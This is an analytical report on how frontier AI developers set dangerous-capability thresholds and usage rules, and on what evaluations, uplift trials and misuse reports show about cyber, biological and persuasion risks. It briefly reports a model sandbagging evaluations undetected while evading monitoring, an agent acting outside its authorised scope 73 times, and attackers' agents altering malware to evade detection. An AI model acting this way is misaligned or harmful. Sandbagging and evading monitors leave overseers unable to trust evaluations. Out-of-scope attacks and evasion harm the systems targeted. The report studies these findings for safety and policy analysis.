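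Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the design and deployment of a weapon. Anthropic suggests there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists. It described the change as a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model could greatly speed up an expert team without being able to replace its rarest specialists.

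The February rewrite also removed nuclear and radiological risks and all references to cyber operations. Cyber had never been a formal category, but Anthropic had listed it as a capability under active assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the changes in the policy and suggested that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics in 2025 because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and because the need for fissile material and specialized equipment creates large physical barriers. The lack of a threshold here reflects how hard the danger is to assess. OpenAI's own analysis still suggested that nuclear risks were likely to be substantially more severe.

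OpenAI's other thresholds may change soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after GPT-6 Astra came close to the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI still used the 2025 wording when it rated the model in September.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added manipulation

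OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, included persuasion as a category. The category's Critical level described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. The April 2025 revision removed the category, leaving persuasion largely to usage rules.

OpenAI gave three reasons. Persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria, which require severe harm. Many of the problems also needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where content came from, which OpenAI was helping to develop. Finally, the company already had other measures, including its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, its rules for how models should behave, and its investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework as a whole split safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer risk categories.

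In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's argument about persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. The old Critical threshold supports his objection. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests could presumably talk engineers into disabling a safety system or officials into a disastrous decision. OpenAI's reasoning fits the models of 2025 better than the model this threshold described, but a threshold is meant to detect an ability before it does damage.

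Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation and said the threshold built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. The company told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for this capability, some with human participants. In a study published in March, Google DeepMind (2026) measured both how well a model's manipulation worked and how readily the model attempted it.

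The two companies disagree less about the facts than these decisions suggest. Google DeepMind calls its threshold exploratory and says research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. It also recommends only moderate security for models that reach the threshold, because the harm would unfold relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI had similar reasons for concluding that persuasion did not qualify for its framework and removing it, but Google DeepMind included the risk while still working out how to measure it.

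OpenAI partly reversed its position in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations, lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks. It mentions influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The section on manipulation has no risk tiers, unlike the sections on weapons, cyber operations and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

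That argument is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on networks of accounts and leave patterns a developer can look for across many users. It is weaker for the ability Google DeepMind's threshold describes, in which a model changes one person's mind over a long conversation. Monitoring would at best reveal that effect after it had happened.

### Thresholds and prohibitions compared

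Comparing the frameworks with the usage policies shows gaps in both directions.

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Both | Both | Threshold; prohibited only indirectly |
| Cyber operations | Both | **Prohibition only** | Both |
| Manipulation and influence | **Prohibition only** | **Prohibition only** | Exploratory threshold; prohibitions cover deception |
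| Automated AI research | **Threshold only** | **Threshold only** | **Threshold only** |
| Loss of control | Neither, but under study | **Threshold only** | **Threshold only** |
| Child sexual abuse material | **Prohibition only** | **Prohibition only** | **Prohibition only** |

Prohibited uses and dangerous capabilities match best for biological and chemical weapons. Even so, Google's list of prohibited uses does not name these weapons, although its laboratory has two capability levels for them.

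Anthropic has the most detailed prohibitions on cyber operations, but it is the one company without a threshold for them. It added its section on computer and network attacks partly because its models had become more capable, yet in 2026 it removed cyber operations from its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported models that can find and exploit unknown flaws, so they seem to disagree more about how severe the harm could be than about what the models can do. OpenAI considers this ability a possible route to catastrophe. Few cyberattacks would meet Anthropic's definition of catastrophe, since most, even very costly ones, would not destabilize the world.

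A company can address a danger without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its scaling policy, and it initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations. But an outsider can't point to a level of cyber ability at which the scaling policy would have required that limited release.

Google's manipulation threshold depends on how much a model changes people's beliefs and behaviour, while its prohibitions depend on whether the user deceives someone. The threshold therefore covers truthful but manipulative messages, which the prohibitions largely miss.

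The gap is widest for automated AI research, although the main risk comes from the developers' own work, which a usage policy does not govern. Google DeepMind uses its own rate of progress to help judge whether a model has reached its AI research thresholds, because it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into such research than it does.

A usage policy can also do little to prevent loss of control, except by restricting what users tell a model to do. The topics OpenAI is studying include a model copying itself, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". A developer could forbid users to give such instructions, and existing bans on hacking would cover some of them.

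Two sets of legal rules now influence what the frameworks cover. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, used the same four in an example framework. California's SB 53 concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It applies only if a model gave expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carried out a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Unlike the EU code, it does not list manipulation.

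OpenAI's legal framework follows both the Code and SB 53, and its threshold for harm is much lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would count as a systemic risk under the legal framework but fall far short of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. Neither the Code nor SB 53 has a separate category for automated AI research, and OpenAI places self-improvement under loss of control.

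### Cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical in any domain. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced as a precaution that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the model met that level, a finding that required stronger evidence than the earlier announcement.

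Part of that evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100%. But a perfect score on a public test is hard to interpret because the training data may have included the flaws or their solutions, a problem known as contamination. The test also can't distinguish a model that gets everything right from a stronger one.

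OpenAI therefore built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack that it could not have learned from published solutions.

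The internal set reduces the contamination problem but is still small and narrow. If a model solved 18 of 20 such problems, its true success rate on similar flaws could plausibly be between about 70% and 97%. Success against one browser component, even a well-defended one, is only indirect evidence that a model could attack hospital networks or industrial machinery.

Astra went further in expert-led assessments, where it found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into complete attacks. In the browser, it broke out of the isolation meant to contain malicious pages and ran commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, it gave an ordinary user account full control.

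These results are strong evidence that the model can do what previously required rare specialists. They do not by themselves show that it meets the whole Critical threshold, which refers to flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's rating was a judgement based on all its evidence, including private benchmarks. The company published its examples to support that judgement, and outsiders can more easily see from them that the ability is real than tell how widely it extends.

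The V8 results also come from a version of Astra that most users do not have, because OpenAI tested it with the access it gives to approved defenders. This is appropriate for a capability evaluation, which should show what a model can do if its safeguards fail, but the results overstate what an ordinary customer could obtain.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This distinction matters because an attacker who already knows of a flaw mainly needs help exploiting it, while one who doesn't has to find or buy one first. ExploitBench starts from known flaws, so Astra's perfect score reflects its ability to exploit them. The unknown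 flaws that Astra found in V8 and in the expert-led assessments are more relevant to its ability to find flaws.

### Biology tests and thresholds that developers cannot rule out

The evidence in biology is less direct, because testers can't ask a model to produce a weapon and see whether it works. OpenAI instead uses expert-written tests that cover the stages from planning an attack to carrying it out, including solving problems in laboratory work. It also tests whether a model can use relevant tools.

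OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, one level below its cyber rating. A model can reach the Critical level by creating a new deadly virus or chemical threat entirely on its own, or by enabling a human expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The High rating therefore implies that OpenAI did not consider Astra capable of either. The technology site Notebookcheck mentioned only the first capability when it explained the rating.

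OpenAI writes that it has sometimes given models a High rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that they had crossed the threshold, even without direct evidence that they had. Two models with the same rating may therefore have very different evidence behind them.

Anthropic has been especially open about this uncertainty. It introduced its stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

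Anthropic responded by applying the protections without establishing that its models had crossed the threshold. This is sensible when a mistaken release could contribute to an epidemic and the protections are not too burdensome. However, Anthropic found that the lack of a clear result weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. Strict safeguards on biology are also not enough to establish that models add much harm there, since a developer may have adopted them only because it could no longer rule that out.

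| Domain and model | Developer's conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, GPT-6 Astra | Meets Critical | Benchmarks and expert-led attacks on hardened software |
| Biology and chemistry, GPT-6 Astra | High, not Critical | OpenAI's rating under its framework |
| Biology and chemistry, Anthropic's models as of February 2026 | Could not confidently place them above or below the threshold | Quick tests of knowledge and an ambiguous laboratory trial |
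| AI research, Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the threshold then in force, but increasingly hard to rule out | Partly subjective assessments |

Since February 2026, Anthropic has also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. They therefore come closer to estimating expected harm than a list of test scores does, but the scaling policy requires them to cover only weapons, sabotage and automated research. Covering cyber operations or manipulation is not required.

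### What a capability test cannot show

A test can underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may later find better tools or ways of prompting it. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It considered a large underestimate unlikely.

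Models may also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This does not mean that Astra hid its abilities in the tests used to rate it, but it makes a low score less reassuring. OpenAI's framework calls for either methods that overcome sandbagging or a cautious assumption about the model's true ability.

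A high score can overstate how dangerous a model is, because most quick tests measure a stand-in for the dangerous task. OpenAI states that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. OpenAI also treats test results as a lower bound on a model's ability, so how much a low score rules out depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability.

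Even a perfect measurement of ability would not show marginal harm. In an invented example, a cyberattack requires a working exploit and then several further steps, such as avoiding detection and collecting a ransom, which together succeed half the time.

| | Attackers who lack exploits | Attackers who can usually buy them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having an exploit without the model | 10% | 90% |
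| Chance of a successful attack without the model | 5% | 45% |
| Chance of having an exploit with the model | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of a successful attack with the model | 50% | 50% |
| Increase | 45 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The model would score 100% on a test of writing exploits in both cases, yet it raises the first group's chance of success by nine times as much as the second's. The score doesn't show which group is more typical, or how many people in either group would attempt an attack. Similarly, a model may correctly answer every question about a biological procedure, but its user may lack the manual skill, materials or patience to carry it out.

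Capability tests also don't measure how defenders use the same ability. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models that reach its cyber threshold, partly because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage if a model were stolen. Astra's evaluation gives a small example of the benefit to defenders. The model found two previously unknown flaws in V8, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

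## What experiments with people show about uplift

An uplift trial tests whether people do a task better with a model than without one. Researchers randomly assign participants either to a control group, which uses ordinary tools such as a search engine, or to a group that gets the same tools plus one or more models. Both groups attempt a task that stands in for one step of a real attack, such as drafting a laboratory plan or breaking into a test network, and the researchers compare their results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't.

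A trial measures a model's effect against a baseline, which is whatever tools the control group uses. Anthropic uses the internet as the baseline for its models because it is the most easily accessible alternative. A trial can also compare two models, but it then shows only which one helps more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. A model can also make people worse at a task, for example by giving them confident but wrong advice.

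Few developers had reported such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven companies and listed a trial at only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

### Biology tasks at a computer

The clearest gains in biology come from tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight tests relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could consult several AI models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The others could use the internet but not AI tools.

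Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2.63 to 6.87. But these figures are ratios of odds, and odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

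On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and experts 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which weakens this as evidence that models give novices expert ability. The novice sample was also small, with only ten people answering the written questions and switching between working with and without models.

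On one long virology task, novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone had received the research paper that described the underlying method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage. If so, models help novices partly by leading them to the right source.

Novices also failed to get the most out of the models. On a test of molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. Safeguards do not seem to have been the main obstacle, because 89.6% of participants with models didn't indicate any difficulty getting past them. However, some of these participants may have met refusals they didn't mention.

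### Developers' trials of laboratory planning

Anthropic's trials with trained biologists show that a model can improve a plan without making it work. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic gave people with PhD-level training in biology, but no weapons background, 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked the plans for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

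The 12 participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their plans, against 6.6 for the 10 who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than a control group of six with only the internet. But the best plan still had two critical failures, and Anthropic had decided in advance that only an average below 1.8 would be notable. A plan with four critical failures will still fail, as one with seven would, unless someone notices and fixes them in the laboratory. Fewer failures are therefore a sign of progress towards dangerous help, but they may not yet increase the chance of success.

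In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Expert graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noted that the model sometimes added detail to unworkable ideas without challenging them. This trial had no control group, so its finding on uplift depends on the graders' opinions of how much the model helped.

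Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, tested its Beam model against a baseline of Kimi K3, a rival's open-weight model. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten people without a science background used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Each had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median was zero in both groups. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the group's mean would have been about 1.1.

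Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't support that conclusion by itself, because no one worked with the internet alone. The task was also too hard to compare the models well. Because 17 of 20 people scored zero, the trial could not detect any help that fell short of a partly workable plan. The result does suggest that most novices could not produce even such a plan in five hours with either model.

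### Biology in the laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial that tested whether novices could turn such help into laboratory work. The research organization Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. METR (2026) published an account by one of the trial's organizers.

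The participants used a harmless virus in five tasks that modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

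The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small for such a hard task. Its designers had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and forecasters with strong track records had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in success.

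The model group did better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the model group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded, a significant difference. That comparison is less reliable because different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

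Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is more likely than none, and a factor much larger than 2.6 is unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

### Why written and laboratory results differ

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and struggle to put into words. For example, keeping cells free of contamination takes manual skill and a trained eye, which written tests don't measure. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single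 model, presumably because a video can show a technique that text only describes.

However, lack of skill was not the only obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the model group's transcripts and notebooks for one task, molecular cloning, which involves joining pieces of DNA. Many people who had requested the correct materials had also requested others and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The original analysis had recorded that 56 people requested the correct materials and 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work.

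The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, instead of 21% under the original coding. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice about choices that required only computation, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial might well find more uplift. But people who made the right choices may also have been more careful at the bench, so fixing the advice would not necessarily raise everyone else's success rate to 41%.

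Unlike the experts who write test questions, novices may not ask a model precise questions or notice implausible answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although judging the health of cells is partly visual. Heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think them less useful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

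These explanations came from notebooks, transcripts and surveys, not from comparing success rates. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour. Such descriptions help explain why people fail, but they cannot measure how much AI changes the chance of success, which marginal harm depends on.

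### Cyber operations

Fewer trials have measured uplift for attackers in cyber operations than in biology. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a useful recent trial of penetration testing, in which people attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by their experience of this work. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other could not use any language model. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical test network. The researchers also had the model attack the network alone.

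| | People with the model | People without it | The model alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, weighted by severity | 66.0 | 26.8 | 76 |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Obtained findings inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be chance. People with the model were also 4.3 times as likely to obtain findings inside the internal network. Treating the groups as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 13 for that ratio, so the size of the advantage is much less certain than its existence. Skill still mattered a great deal. Someone without the model got the highest individual score, and the group without it made 11 High or Critical findings that the other group missed.

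Some usage policies, including Anthropic's, depend on whether the user has authorization. All 40 participants had authorization for a defined set of targets, yet 15 of the 20 with the model went beyond it. They made 505 attempts on forbidden targets, compared with eight by people without the model. Four participants made most of these attempts, but going beyond the authorized targets was also common among the rest. Even when a policy correctly limits use to authorized people, their work can still go out of bounds, because an agent may attack systems that its user never meant to include.

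Models can also help defenders who lack training. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 people on recognizing phishing messages and detecting intrusions. People raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions when they worked with a model. Any estimate of marginal harm in cyber operations should subtract this kind of benefit, but a trial that gives the model only to attackers doesn't measure it.

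### Why autonomous agents weaken the measure

Uplift is most informative when the person does much of the work and the model advises, and less so as agents take over the whole task. In the penetration-testing trial, the model alone outscored the average person in either group. However, most people who used the model got into the internal network, and the model alone never did, so human judgement still helped with the hardest part. A more capable agent, such as GPT-6 Astra, might not need that help.

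In that situation, comparing people with and without the agent mostly measures how good the agent is. Differences in skill between users would matter less, and a trial with novices could give nearly the same result as one with professionals. Marginal harm would then depend on how many people would start an attack, what it would cost them, and how well the targets defend themselves, none of which an uplift trial measures.

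A control group with no access to language models is also becoming unrealistic. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 159 had used tools based on language models for this work in the previous year. Comparison with such a group is therefore a poor guide to what one company's refusal would achieve, since a refused user would probably turn to another model.

The same change is beginning in biology planning tasks. When Anthropic let Mythos Preview write the virus plan as an agent, five runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than biologists working with the model. Someone still has to carry out such a plan in a laboratory, so trials with people will probably remain useful for longer in biology than in cyber operations.

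### Persuasion

Persuasion experiments differ slightly in that the participants are the targets, and the outcome is how far their attitudes move. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants. The researchers used 19 models to argue about 707 political issues and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

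The experiments compared several ways to make a model more persuasive. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Instructions in the prompt raised it by as much as 27%. These are relative increases. If a hypothetical model moved opinion by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% increase would bring the shift to about 12 points and a 27% increase to about 10.

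Personalization and model scale mattered less for persuasion than training and prompting. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gains from training and prompting to the models' ability to quickly find and present relevant information. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also systematically made the models' claims less accurate.

Measuring uplift also requires comparing AI with human persuaders, since campaigns have always been able to employ people to argue for them. The first study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a separate persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. Early AI systems had been no more persuasive than people on average, and those that faced professional debaters had not matched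 them.

Even a model only as persuasive as a person could increase harm, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once at little cost. The comparison with debaters doesn't account for this advantage. It also concerns written dialogue, so it is weaker evidence about doorstep conversations or speeches, where a person's voice and presence may matter more.

### The evidence on personalized voter targeting

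The experiments suggest that Anthropic's former ban on personalized voter targeting covered only a minor source of persuasive power. A campaign could gain more from telling a model to use more facts, or from training it to persuade, than from personalizing messages, and neither method requires knowing anything about individual voters.

The case against the old rule is incomplete because targeting also means choosing whom to contact, and experiments that assign people to conversations do not test the value of that choice. A campaign that uses personal data to find undecided voters in a close district could gain a lot even if it sends them all the same message. The rule may also have had other purposes, such as protecting privacy, that don't depend on how well personalization works.

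The remaining rules against deception cover some of the risk, because the most persuasive methods also produce more false claims. But a campaign can ask a model for a persuasive, fact-filled case and spread its errors without intending to deceive anyone. Rules that require an intention to deceive, as most of Google's rules on the subject do, would not clearly apply. A requirement to check the claims in automated political messages would fit these findings better than a ban on personalization.

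Usage policies are harder to apply to post-training, the strongest method in the experiments. Ordinary customers of a hosted model can change its instructions, but only people with access to its training or to downloadable parameters can retrain it. Post-training is therefore available mostly to developers and people who use open-weight models.

### Strength of evidence and distance from harm

The three domains differ in how well researchers have measured uplift and in how much separates a trial's outcome from real harm.

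| | Biology | Cyber operations | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest experiment described here | 153 novices, eight weeks in a laboratory | 40 people in matched pairs, eight hours | 76,977 people in three experiments |
| Result | No significant difference in completing the core tasks | Higher scores in 18 of 20 pairs | Training and prompting raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and 27% |
| What an attacker or campaign must still do | Obtain materials, make a dangerous agent and release it | Find a real target, avoid detection and turn access into damage or money | Reach people, hold their attention and affect what they do |

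Persuasion has the best statistical evidence of uplift. Cyber operations have the task closest to a real attack, since the same actions would be a crime without permission. In biology, the evidence of uplift in laboratory work is weak, and the tasks tested are the furthest from causing harm. This order is almost the reverse of the priorities in the developers' safety frameworks, where thresholds for biological weapons are the most common of the three and thresholds for manipulation are the least common.

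The reversal isn't necessarily a mistake, because an epidemic could kill far more people than one network intrusion. But the laboratory trial has not established a large effect, so the case for strict rules on biology rests on caution and on how severe the harm could be.

A large effect in a trial may not produce an equally large rise in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future repeat of the laboratory trial in which models multiplied novices' success by five. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The trial had provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, whereas an attacker would need to obtain the laboratory and materials, plan the work, and complete the whole sequence.

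### Limits of the trials

Small samples are a common weakness of developers' trials. With ten people in each group and no successes in the control group, at least five people with the model would have to succeed for an ordinary two-sided test to find a significant difference. A trial of this size can detect a large effect, but a developer should not treat a nonsignificant result as evidence of safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, recommends that developers state what a trial has enough statistical power to detect.

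The same standard warns that control groups may use AI by accident, since search engines now include it, or secretly after hours. Either would make a model look less helpful than it is. The laboratory trial blocked AI tools, and only four people in its control group reported occasional use. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Motivation is harder to reproduce. According to STREAM, proper incentives may greatly affect how people perform. Most participants who answered the written biology questions were hourly staff with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues thought this discouraged cheating, but it may also have reduced effort. A determined attacker might spend months learning to use a model well, while the laboratory trial gave participants four hours of training with AI tools. But an attacker working in secret would lack the equipped laboratory and the safety of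 a supervised study. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

Slow trials also fall behind new models. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. By September, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says improve on earlier models in scientific reasoning. GovAI proposes running new trials about every six months and says a shortage of skilled staff, especially in operations, is a bigger obstacle than cost. The penetration-testing trial was more up to date, but it used a fairly small open-weight model, partly because that model rarely interrupted authorized work for safety reasons. Its results may therefore understate how much the most capable models would help.

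Short follow-up periods are most limiting in experiments on persuasion. An attitude that shifts during a conversation may shift back before an election, and a person who reports a new opinion may still vote as before. Participants have also agreed to have a conversation, while voters can ignore a campaign's message. Repeated contact, however, could produce larger changes than a single conversation does.

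The hardest gap to close is in measuring how much models help skilled attackers. Researchers cannot ethically recruit people who intend to cause harm, have experts build a dangerous pathogen, or have professional hackers attack a working hospital, so they use novices, harmless viruses, written plans and test networks instead. Novices are the easiest group to study, but experts may be the first to do something catastrophic with a model's help, because they start much closer to success. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace world-leading specialists, which a trial with beginners cannot test. GovAI recommends piloting ways to measure expert uplift now, and developing safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

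## What recorded misuse shows

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers for a trial, but attackers do use commercial AI models, and developers catch some of them. Developers describe selected cases in threat reports, security agencies describe the attacks they see, and incident databases collect cases mainly from the news. These records concern real targets and losses, but they have no control group, so finding out what a model added requires estimating what the same attacker would have done without it.

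### Anthropic's September 2026 threat report

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, is one of the most detailed records of misuse and informed the company's latest policy changes. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities without permission by training another model on its answers).

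Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and novel, and says they are not typical misuse. They can show what some attackers achieved with a model, but not how common such attacks are.

Only one of the cases, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. In the others, attackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos and given Fable stricter safeguards, so attackers had reasons to use other models, and their choice doesn't establish that the strongest models would add little harm. Researchers at the Chinese developer Zhipu, for example, gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

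In its section on cyber operations, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have caused without it. This definition is closer to marginal harm than to the improvement in performance that trials measure. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Investigators can see some of this directly, such as how many hours an attacker took to reach a database, but they have to use their own judgement about what would have happened without AI. For example, Anthropic's claim that several campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is plausible, but nobody measured it.

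### Espionage, fake news, phone surveillance and bird flu

In the main espionage case, a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state intelligence went after more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took email from at least eight organizations and copied more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. The group used AI at every stage, though people still chose the targets. The clearest change was in how the group evaded detection. Attackers used to rebuild their tools by hand once security products recognized them, but this group's AI agents watched for detection and modified the malware until the products no longer caught it. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now get around new detections faster than defenders develop them, "at least in theory".

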